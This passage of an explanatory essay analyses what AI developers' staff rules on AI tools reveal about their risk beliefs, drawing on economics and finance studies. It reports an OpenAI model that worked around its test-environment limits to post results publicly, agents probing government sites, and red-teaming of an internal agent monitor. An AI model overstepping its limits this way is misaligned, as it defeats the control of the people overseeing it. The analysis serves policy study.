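# What AI developers' internal usage restrictions reveal about their risk beliefs

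## Internal AI rules and the question they raise

An internal usage restriction is a company rule that bans, limits, delays or sets conditions on its staff's use of an AI tool. Banks, retailers and electronics makers have such rules. AI developers' rules draw special interest because these companies have inside knowledge of their technology and also have a product to sell.

In an early example from June 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was advising employees not to enter confidential material into AI chatbots, according to Dastin and Tong, in *Google, one of AI’s biggest backers, warns own staff about chatbots*. This included Google's own chatbot, Bard, which the company was marketing around the world at the time. A day later, Hetzner (2023), in *Google is warning its staff to beware of the risks*, asked how customers could trust Google's chatbot with their secrets if Google could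 not.

Google gave a fairly mundane explanation for the staff rule, citing a long-standing policy on safeguarding information. Its privacy notice gave the public the same advice about Bard. On that reading, the rule was consistent with what Google told users and clashed only with the tone of its marketing. Still, some observers treat such rules as better evidence of what a company believes about risk than anything it publishes. They rely on revealed preference, which means inferring what someone values or believes from their choices rather than their statements. They reason that a company gives up little by issuing a warning but loses some productivity when a rule slows down its own engineers.

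Whether that thought holds up depends partly on what rules AI developers have set for their own staff and whether those rules match what the companies say publicly about danger. The thought also raises the policy question of whether regulators or independent evaluators should require companies to disclose the rules. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to report which uses of their internal models they prohibit, what acceptable-use policies bind their staff and roughly how many employees have access. California and New York already require developers to report on risks from internal use, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that both states leave companies wide discretion over what goes into the reports.

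The companies at issue are mostly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Much of what they say about danger appears in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a developer's published report on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what each company had committed to.

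A framework can also apply inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers on their safety practices, that its framework would require extra safeguards during the development of a model at the "Critical" capability level, whether or not OpenAI released it. OpenAI added that it had no such model at the time.

### What the rules look like

Most of the known rules take one of these forms, and some combine several.

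- A ban rules out a tool entirely, for everyone or for one group of staff. Press reports use the word loosely. The headline of CBINEWS's *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026) announces that Meta strictly forbids its engineers to use two rival tools, but the article underneath describes limits on engineers in Meta's AI division and a halt to some high-risk tasks.
- An approval requirement leaves the tool open to people who ask for it and give a reason. Two developers told the Future of Life Institute that they restrict "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests, and grant time-limited access to staff who apply with a legitimate research need.
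- A limit on data lets staff use the tool but keeps certain material out of it, as Google's 2023 advice did.
- A limit on tasks rules out certain kinds of work. Alphabet also told its engineers to avoid using chatbot-written code directly. With a developer's own models the stakes can be higher: the examples of prohibited uses that Charnock and colleagues offer include letting a model put code into live service on its own and letting it modify its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
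- A delay holds a new model back from staff for a time. In early 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it.
- A pause withdraws something that staff already had. OpenAI did this with a model built to work on its own for very long periods, after limited internal use turned up failures that earlier tests had missed. The company told the story in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

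AI developers also pause training and public releases, but neither kind of pause is an internal usage restriction. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026 after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two months later that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can stop training its next model while its staff keep using the current one, and it can delay a model's public release while employees work with it every day.

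### Outside tools and a developer's own models

An AI developer's rule about another company's tool can have different reasons from an identical rule about its own model. When staff use an outside tool, information leaves the company, the supplier's terms of service apply, and the supplier may be a direct competitor. These concerns mostly don't apply to a model that runs on the developer's own systems. The remaining concerns are how the model behaves and what employees might do with it, so a restriction on a developer's own model is harder to explain as ordinary commercial secrecy.

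Bard fell somewhere between the two. Google had built it, but it was also a consumer service, and human reviewers might read the conversations. A Google engineer who pasted a confidential plan into Bard exposed it in some of the same ways as any other user would.

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for work inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it. Researchers disagree about whether the term should cover models that the public can also use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits it to systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" because it leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company while customers use them too. They count any model that carries out privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data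 or maintaining core infrastructure. The broad definition is the useful one for studying staff rules, because a company may well restrict its engineers' use of a product that it sells to everyone else, which is the kind of rule that puzzled Hetzner.

Employees often get a model well before anyone outside the company does. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to Delaney and colleagues. The internal version may also lack the usual safety filters, and it often has access to training infrastructure, model weights and private code that the public version cannot reach.

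Much of this access is through coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change software with little human input at each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come up most often in reports of staff rules. The stakes are considerably higher for rules about coding agents than for rules about chatbots. Pasting text into a chatbot puts that text at risk, but a coding agent can act on the company's machines, possibly for hours and with nobody watching each command.

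### The risks a rule may concern

A restriction shows that somebody in the company wanted to prevent something, but that could be anything from a mundane problem to a catastrophe.

The most familiar worry is leaked secrets. Text typed into a public chatbot may reach human reviewers, and Dastin and Tong noted research showing that similar AI could reproduce data from its training. Bad code is a separate worry. Google conceded that Bard could make undesired code suggestions but maintained that it still helped programmers.

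A company faces legal exposure when using a tool may break a contract or a law. Meta's limits are the clearest example. According to CBINEWS, managers feared that engineers using Claude Code and Codex would unintentionally engage in distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The suppliers' terms of service may forbid this. If outputs from its rivals' tools entered Meta's training data, Meta could face a serious dispute with those companies.

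Commercial losses range from giving a competitor useful information to spending too much. The carmaker Tesla was about to cap its employees' AI use at $200 a week, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage* (2026). The cap is an internal usage restriction, but it doesn't suggest that Tesla considers AI dangerous.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI model for a bad purpose. Inside a developer, that person would be an employee or contractor, perhaps one with access to a model that refuses nothing. Stix and colleagues give the example of a rogue employee who tampers with training data so that later models inherit a hidden loyalty to him. Misalignment is an AI model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developer or user, even when no one involved means harm. OpenAI observed a mild case in the model whose use it later paused. Staff had told the model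 to post some results only to the company's Slack, but a second set of instructions asked it to post them on a public website. The model worked around the limits on its test environment and posted them there.

Delaney and colleagues divide the dangers of internal use in the same way, into insider threats and autonomous misbehaviour by AI. They argue that either could lead to sabotaged research, large-scale attacks or the theft of a model's weights. For each threat, they ask whether the means, motive and opportunity exist. Most internal usage restrictions limit opportunity. A 24-hour delay, for example, keeps a model away from the company's systems for a day but leaves its capabilities and motives unchanged.

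Safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, which arise mainly through misuse and misalignment. A rule against pasting client lists into a chatbot is therefore little evidence of whether a company believes its own framework. The delay for Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence, because Anthropic said it wanted to "reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against Anthropic's interests" from inside its own systems. Few of the known rules come with such an explicit reason, and a single rule can serve several purposes. When asked about Meta's limits, for example, the company's spokesperson did not mention distillation and spoke instead of keeping engineers responsibly focused on high-impact work.

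### How the rules become known

When a developer releases a model, outsiders can try it, test it and complain about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment generates no such signals. A memo to staff doesn't either. The public has learned about developers' internal AI rules through a few channels, each of which reveals some kinds of information but not others.

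The stories about Google in 2023 and Meta in 2026 came from leaks. Four people described Google's advice to Reuters, and the company then confirmed the part about confidential material, which makes that account more reliable than most. Leakers presumably choose rules that they resent or that make their employer look hypocritical, so more mundane rules go unreported. Stories also lose detail as they are retold. Yicai's *内部文件显示Meta因担心模型蒸馏风险，对Claude和Codex使用施加限制* covered the Meta limits in one sentence, without specifying which staff or tasks they applied to.

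Companies also write the public accounts of their own rules and choose when to publish them. OpenAI published its account of the paused model on 20 July 2026, several weeks after it had restored limited access, so outsiders learned of the problem and the fix at the same time. In the post, OpenAI is frank about some embarrassing failures, but it also presents the episode as support for its preferred approach of releasing models gradually and learning from use. It might not have published a post about a pause that ended less well.

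Companies responding to a survey can't choose the questions, but they can choose how fully to answer. One developer told the Future of Life Institute plainly that it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployments. Another, asked which safeguards it required, replied that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied by product and type of harm.

System cards tend to go into more detail. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the 24-hour delay, gave the reason for it and admitted that the testing had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff later used the model. But a system card covers one model that the developer has chosen to disclose. It is not where a company would set out its policy on rival tools, and a model that stays secret may never get a card.

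The remaining channel is outside inspection. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so METR had more independence than earlier arrangements allowed.

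The participating companies did keep other kinds of control. Any of them could withdraw without public disclosure, and they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped its decisions. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for its candour, but the arrangement still favours companies that are willing to let inspectors in.

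Inspectors also see mainly what they set out to examine. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Such work can reveal a great deal about misalignment safeguards, but it doesn't show what staff are allowed to do with AI tools, such as whether they may paste a contract into a chatbot.

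Silence about a company's internal AI rules is the hardest thing to interpret, because the company may have no rules, or it may have strict ones and discreet employees. In 2023 Microsoft declined to tell Dastin and Tong whether it had a blanket ban on staff entering confidential information into public AI programs, though one of its executives said that he restricted his own use.

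## How to infer a belief from a company rule

The idea that choices are better evidence than words has a long history in economics, and Paul Samuelson formalized it in 1938. Economists then explained what people bought by its utility, the satisfaction they got from it. Nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson hoped to rid the subject of "the last vestiges of utility analysis" by working only from purchases. He replaced utility with a test of consistency. If a shopper picks X when she could have had Y, she must never pick Y over X when both are available.

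Samuelson's successors found that a shopper who passes a somewhat stricter version of the test buys as if she were maximising some utility function. They also worked out how to construct that function from a finite list of purchases. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how a programme intended to eliminate utility produced the tools for deriving it from choices.

Samuelson's method assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. A company deciding whether to let its engineers use a coding agent can't be sure whether the agent will delete a database, so its decision also depends on how likely it thinks that is. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage used bets to extend the method to uncertain cases. Someone who would rather have $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's choices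 among bets satisfy certain conditions, an observer can represent them with a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. An internal usage restriction resembles a bet because the company gives up some productivity now to avoid a loss that may never come.

### Beliefs and values in one choice

Inferring a belief from a choice is difficult mainly because the choice also reflects what the person values. Beck repeats the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what she eats next. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In his view, a legitimate concern about testing their theories had led them to mistakenly refuse to mention subjective states at all.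 Amartya Sen had made a related complaint in 1973, that economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn from what people say and underestimated how hard it is to learn from what they do.

Some economists reply that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so there is no hidden state for an observer to get wrong. Beck rejects this view, although several philosophers have recently defended it. Whoever is right, the reply doesn't help people who study AI developers' rules, because they want to know the belief behind the rule.

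To infer what a company believes from its rules, observers need to know what it values, and they usually have to guess. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives a similar case with numbers. A man is paralysed, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she ends up $10,000 poorer if he recovers and $90,000 richer if he doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may well value money more if he recovers, because they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, her indifference implies a chance of about 82%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%.

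More bets on his recovery would not settle which number is right. *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* (Drèze, 2018) explains that in standard models, only the product of probability and utility matters to decisions. Economists call this problem state-dependent utility. When Robert Aumann raised it in a letter to Savage, Savage conceded that it was serious but said he would put up with it for lack of a better method.

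Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a husband whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the odds are even, but if she dies, nothing will matter to him, including money. He will therefore bet only on her survival, and an observer using Savage's method, which infers beliefs from bets, would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. Company directors who expect to lose everything in a catastrophe might likewise plan only for futures in which the company survives, and an outsider could mistake this for confidence that it will.

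Baccelli concludes that choices alone support only one weak inference about probability. When someone's choices show that they care what happens if an event occurs, an observer can infer that they give the event a probability above zero. The observer can't infer even that the person thinks one event more likely than another.

Tsakas proposes asking instead about something in which the wife has no stake. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he took, so her bets on that question reflect only her beliefs. Say those bets imply a 60% chance that he got the drug if he recovers and a 30% chance if he doesn't. These figures average out to the known 50% only if she puts his chance of recovery at two in three.

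Nobody can offer an AI developer's board a set of bets like that. Baccelli thinks any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. So anyone who looks only at what AI developers do, and ignores what they say, can't recover the belief. Anthropic's 24-hour delay for Mythos Preview is informative largely because the company also gave a reason for it.

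### When a company should restrict a use

A simple decision rule makes the problem more concrete. Let p be the probability that a use of AI causes harm, L the loss that the company itself would bear, and B the benefit of the use to the company. A company that cares only about its own expected gains restricts the use when

p × L > B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting engineers run a coding agent on live systems is worth $2 million to a company, and that the accident it fears would cost it $100 million. The expected loss equals the benefit when the chance of an accident is 2%. If the company allows the use, it must think the chance is below 2%, and if it forbids it, it must think the chance is higher.

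The accident may also hurt customers and strangers. If society's total loss would be $1 billion and the benefit is still $2 million, society's threshold is only 0.2%. A company that puts the chance at 1% would allow the use, because its expected loss of $1 million is less than the $2 million benefit, but society's expected loss would be $10 million. The company's engineers could therefore be using a tool every day even though the company's own risk estimate implies that the use is too dangerous for society. Bankruptcy widens the gap between the company's loss and society's, because a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, however many people an accident harms.

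Observers rarely know the company's loss from an accident, L, to within a factor of ten, and an error in L changes the inferred probability of the accident, p, by the same factor. If the accident would cost the company only $10 million, the same permission is consistent with the company believing that p is anything below 20%.

A single decision gives only an upper or a lower limit on p, but several decisions about the same model can narrow the range. Say the company allows the use worth $2 million but forbids a $500,000 use that has the same probability of causing the same $100 million accident. Then p lies between 0.5% and 2%.

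The cost of a restriction also affects what it reveals about a company's beliefs. A short delay that costs $50,000 in lost work is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by at least 0.05 percentage points. A company needs much less concern about risk to justify a cheap precaution than to justify a ban, so an observer who sees only that the company "restricted" a model will tend to overestimate that concern.

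Company rules also differ from Savage's bets because a company can change p, while a gambler can't change the weather. A company that records and reviews every command a coding agent runs may allow a use because the monitoring makes an accident unlikely, not because it trusts the model. The same permission at a company with no monitoring would suggest much more trust in the model itself.

Most uses carry several risks at once, so the company compares B with the sum of the expected losses. A restriction then shows that the total was too high, but not whether the company was worried about a lawsuit, a leak or a rogue model.

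### How far a rule should move an observer

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. It relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In its odds form, the rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer is 20% confident that a developer's leaders believe their own model could do serious harm through misalignment. Her odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then learns that the developer forbids its staff to paste confidential data into chatbots. Nearly every company has such a rule, so she puts its probability at 0.9 if the leaders hold the belief and 0.8 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, which raises her odds to 0.28. Dividing 0.28 by 1.28 gives a probability of 22%, so the rule has barely changed her confidence.

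Now suppose the developer pauses its staff's use of its own model at considerable cost. Few companies would do this without a serious worry, so she might put the probability of a pause at 0.5 if the developer has such a worry and 0.05 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5 and her confidence from 20% to 71%.

| What the observer learns | Probability if leaders hold the belief | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
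|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff may not paste secrets into chatbots | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| The developer paused staff use of its own model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| The developer has never done so | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |
| She has heard of no pause, but half of all pauses stay secret | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.77 | 16% |

These numbers are also invented, and different estimates would give different answers. But the arithmetic shows that even a strict rule may be weak evidence of a belief if companies without that belief would often adopt the same rule.

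An observer can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a leaked security policy contains a data rule, an approval requirement and a limit on tasks, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. An observer who treats them as independent will multiply the ratios to get 8 and raise the probability that the company holds the belief from 20% to 67%. If one cautious security chief wrote all three, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the probability should be closer to 33%.

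### Anthropic's rule for job applicants

For a while, Anthropic's job application form encouraged the use of AI on the job but told candidates, "please do not use AI assistants during the application process". The software developer Simon Willison quoted the form on his blog on 2 February 2025 (Willison, 2025). Anthropic wanted to learn about candidates' personal interest in the company and to judge how well they communicated without AI. Two days later, *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates* (Burleigh, 2025) reported the request.

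Applicants aren't staff, so Anthropic's request for unaided answers wasn't strictly an internal usage restriction. It is still a useful test of the method, because it covered the company's own product and the motive had nothing to do with danger. An employer that thought Claude perfectly safe would have as much reason to want unaided answers as one that feared it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Goldman Sachs told candidates for one of its programmes not to use ChatGPT or Google's search engine during interviews, and nobody concluded that the bank thought Google was dangerous. If anything, Anthropic's request suggests that it thought Claude was good enough to hide an applicant's weaknesses.

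That July, Anthropic relaxed the rule. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) invites applicants to write a first draft themselves and then refine it with Claude. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews or take-home assessments unless the company says so. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggested possible reasons for the change: the ban was hard to police, the new rule encouraged people to use the product, and Anthropic was already using Claude to write job descriptions and improve interview questions. None of these involves a new view of Claude's safety. It would be wrong to infer that Anthropic imposed the original rule out of fear of Claude or relaxed it because it had been reassured.

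In the same guidance, Anthropic says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions. This limit on the company's own conduct drew less attention. It is closer to a real internal usage restriction, but concern about fairness is enough to explain it. Jimmy Gould, Anthropic's head of talent, mentioned fairness and bias when he announced the new policy.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

A company that expects outsiders to read its rules may write them partly for show. Signalling theory, from economics, helps show when this makes the rules unreliable evidence of what the company believes. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Schooling doesn't raise anyone's output, but each unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group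 0.5, in money and effort.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't go to school. A more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so he does, and the employer can tell them apart. A signal must cost more for people who lack the quality in question, because if it were equally expensive for everyone, everyone would make the same choice.

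The same reasoning applies to the coding agent with a benefit of $2 million and a possible loss of $100 million. Leaders who put the chance of an accident at 3% expect a ban to save $3 million, for a net gain of $1 million. Leaders who put it at 0.1% expect to save only $100,000, for a net loss of $1.9 million. A ban therefore separates worried leaders from unworried ones if outsiders don't know about it. But if a reputation for caution would bring in more than $1.9 million from nervous customers, the unworried leaders will impose the ban too.

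If publicity raised the chance of a pause by a developer without the belief from 0.05 to 0.25 in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to 2. The observer would then end up 33% confident that the developer holds the belief, instead of 71%.

Spence remarked that a student "need not think of himself as signaling". The same is true of a manager who writes a memo meant only for colleagues. A private rule can't earn the company any public credit, so a leaked memo is in this respect better evidence of what the company believes than a blog post about the same rule. But companies know that memos leak, and some managers may write with that in mind.

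CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI developers. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic could not recover what it lost by waiting, which made the delay more credible than a promise to be careful. But the public could also see and admire this decision, which is not true of most internal usage restrictions.

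Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, but that it carries less as the two sides' interests move apart. For example, a regulator might want to match the strictness of a rule to an AI model's danger, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the developer knows the danger but always wants a rule that is 0.1 laxer. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, where all levels of danger are equally likely beforehand and both sides dislike large errors much more than small ones, the developer can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator knows that the developer would have an incentive to understate the danger in any finer claim. If the developer wants a rule that is at least 0.25 laxer, the regulator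 can't learn anything from what the developer says.

AI developers' public statements could understate or overstate the risks they believe in. A company that fears regulation has a motive to play down the danger, but a company that is raising money may gain by sounding alarmed, because a dangerous model is also impressive. False statements to investors or regulators can lead to penalties, so a warning in a securities filing deserves more weight than the same warning in an interview.

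### Whether a company has one belief

So far, we have treated "the company" as if it held a single probability. But real AI developers have lawyers, security staff and researchers, who worry about different things and often disagree. Philosophers also disagree about whether an institution can believe or want anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who regard preferences as states of mind think that institutions, like machines and plants, lack such states, although their behaviour may still look like choice. Functionalists, who define a preference by its role in guiding action, can more easily accept that a company has preferences.

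Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies can be agents with beliefs of their own, and show that a group's belief may differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three departments have to decide whether to restrict a model, and the developer restricts a model only if it is capable of sabotage and the company's monitoring would miss it.

| Department | Is the model capable of sabotage? | Would monitoring miss it? | Restrict the model? |
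|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research | Yes | No | No |
| Legal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the departments vote on the restriction itself, they reject it by two to one, even though most of them accept each of the two grounds for it. If they instead vote on each ground and base the decision on those results, they impose it. Two companies whose staff hold identical opinions could therefore have opposite rules because one votes on the restriction and the other votes on the grounds.

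In many companies, a single department can block a tool without a vote. If legal, security and research each have a 20% chance of objecting to a new coding agent, independently and for their own reasons, the chance that at least one objects is 49%. In that case, a restriction is weak evidence about what the chief executive believes. Permission is better evidence, because it means all three departments were willing to allow the tool.

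Departments also weigh risks and benefits differently. The head of security takes the blame for a leak but gets little credit when engineers write code faster. Her personal B is close to zero, so she may ban a tool at a value of p that the chief executive would accept. It is usually safer to attribute the belief to whoever made the rule than to the whole company.

### Whom the rule limits

Even when nobody will explain a rule, looking at who has to follow it helps identify the worry behind it. A developer may limit the public's use of a model, its own staff's use, both or neither, and each combination fits some worries better than others.

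| | Staff can use the model freely | Staff face limits |
|---|---|---|
| **The public can use it freely** | Little worry, or a risk that the developer accepts | Leaks, legal exposure, or misalignment in a model with special access |
| **The public faces limits** | Misuse by outsiders | Misalignment, or a danger that arises whoever uses the model |

A developer that fears criminals will use its model to plan attacks has good reason to keep it from the public, but less reason to keep it from engineers it has vetted and can supervise. If those engineers use the model every day while the public waits, the developer is probably worried about misuse. Vetting users doesn't reduce the risk from a misaligned model, and giving the model more access inside the company increases it. Limits on staff use therefore suggest a fear of misalignment or, more mundanely, of leaks.

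The content of a rule often helps show whether a company is worried about leaks or misalignment. A rule about what employees may type into a tool suggests a worry about leaks, especially if another company runs the tool. A rule about which systems the model may reach, or how long it may run unattended, suggests a worry about misalignment. Anthropic's delay for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's pause both belong in the bottom right corner of the grid, as one would expect if the companies were worried about the models themselves.

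Whom a rule restricts can suggest the wrong belief. A developer may hold back a public release because it lacks computing power or the product isn't finished, not because it fears misuse. It may also limit its staff's use of AI to save money, as Tesla planned to do. Limits on staff sometimes do reflect a fear of misuse, in this case by employees. A developer that makes its researchers apply for temporary access to a model that will comply with any request is probably worried about what one of them might ask for.

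## Studies that infer beliefs from insiders' own choices

Researchers have inferred beliefs from conduct in fields where they could check the inference or at least rule out some alternative explanations. The best-known studies are of bankers, fund managers and doctors, who know more than their customers about what they sell or recommend.

### Bankers and their houses

After US house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, many people suspected that Wall Street had seen the crash coming. Banks had been bundling mortgages into securities and selling them to investors, which is called securitisation, and emails that surfaced in later lawsuits showed some employees calling the products garbage. If these employees expected a crash and kept selling anyway, bad incentives were to blame; otherwise, they were badly mistaken about their own market.

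*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tries to infer the employees' beliefs about house prices from their own homes. A home is a large part of most households' wealth, so anyone who expects prices to crash has a strong reason not to buy a second one, whatever their employer pays them to sell. The paper treats homes as better evidence than shares in the employee's own company, which people may hold out of loyalty. An AI researcher's shares in her employer are poor evidence of her beliefs for the same reason.

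The study sampled 400 securitisation managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, close enough to the mortgage market to notice trouble. The two comparison groups were 400 equity analysts who worked for similar firms but didn't cover housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't practise real estate law. Public records showed which homes each person had bought and sold.

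If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, they sold slightly less often than the analysts in each of those years. In 2005, they bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts was statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers was not. The managers' extra buying was greatest in Southern California, where the bubble was much larger than in New York.

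The managers' portfolios also returned an estimated 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010, and the managers' trading accounted for an estimated 2.7 points of that gap. Managers who worked for sellers of mortgage securities did worse than those who worked for buyers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew they were selling bad securities.

Large bonuses don't seem to have led the managers to buy homes despite any fears. People who know their bonuses won't last should buy cheaper homes relative to their income, and the managers didn't. They don't seem to have shifted the risk to their lenders either, because their typical mortgage stayed at about 80% of the purchase price throughout.

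Cheng and colleagues conclude that explanations of the crisis need to include distorted beliefs as well as bad incentives. The two can reinforce each other, since a lender who is paid to make careless loans will be even more careless if he thinks house prices never fall. The study can't show whether bad incentives also caused the distorted beliefs.

The managers' decisions about their own homes are evidence of what they thought about house prices in general, not about subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers at the centre of the crisis. Some managers may also have hedged in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available at the time. But Cheng and colleagues reported in a preliminary 2012 version of their paper that real estate lawyers had done better with their own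 homes than the securitisation managers, so some informed people may have judged the market better.

### Fund managers and their own money

Since 2005, US mutual funds have had to disclose how much their managers personally invest in them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, introduced this requirement to help investors judge whether a manager's interests matched theirs. Under the SEC's *Disclosure Regarding Portfolio Managers of Registered Management Investment Companies* (2004), a fund reports each named manager's holding in one of seven bands, from "none" to "over $1,000,000". The SEC chose bands rather than exact amounts to protect managers' privacy.

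Several commenters on the proposal objected that a manager who owns no shares in a fund may still have full confidence in it. For example, a 30-year-old who runs a cautious bond fund might sensibly put her own retirement savings in stocks. The SEC accepted that managers could have such reasons but kept the requirement, noting that a fund could explain them in its disclosure.

The new data soon allowed researchers to test whether managers' holdings predicted fund performance. *Portfolio manager ownership and fund performance* (Khorana, Servaes and Wedge, 2007) found that almost half of managers had money in their own funds, though usually not much. Funds did better afterwards if their managers owned more of them, with risk-adjusted performance improving by about three basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each basis point of the fund that the manager owned.

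Managers may know whether their funds are likely to do well and invest accordingly, in which case their holdings reveal a belief. Alternatively, managers may work harder when their own money is at stake. Khorana and colleagues favoured the second explanation.

*What Do Mutual Fund Managers' Private Portfolios Tell Us about Their Skills?* (Ibert 2023) argues that managers' personal investments reflect private knowledge. Records from Sweden's wealth tax, which was levied until 2007, show what 363 fund managers personally owned. Only 24% had invested in their own funds. Those managers' funds beat their benchmarks by an average of 0.45 percentage points a year after fees, while the other managers' funds fell short by 0.42 points.

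Swedish fund managers didn't have to disclose their holdings, so they had little opportunity to invest for show. Ibert found no sign that customers put more money into funds whose managers had invested in them. Studying these holdings therefore avoids the problem of companies adopting cautious rules to impress outsiders.

*Managerial Ownership Changes and Mutual Fund Performance* (Martin and Sonnenburg, 2015) found that performance improved most when the fund's parent company required managers to increase their holdings, and that these managers traded more afterwards. A compulsory investment doesn't show whether a manager is confident in the fund, so the incentive to work harder probably explains at least part of the link between ownership and performance. Likewise, if an AI developer requires its engineers to use its own coding agent, their use of it is not evidence that they trust it.

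The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ibert found a much weaker link in Sweden than Khorana and colleagues had found in the US, and he cites a Finnish study that found none. He also warns that dividing a manager's holding by the size of the fund, as earlier researchers did, can create a false link. If small funds tend to do better anyway, the same holding will look larger in the funds likely to perform well.

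### Doctors and their patients

Doctors sometimes recommend one treatment and choose another for themselves. To find out how often, Ubel and colleagues (2011) gave US primary care doctors one of two hypothetical cases and randomly assigned each doctor to imagine being the patient or to advise one (*Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*).

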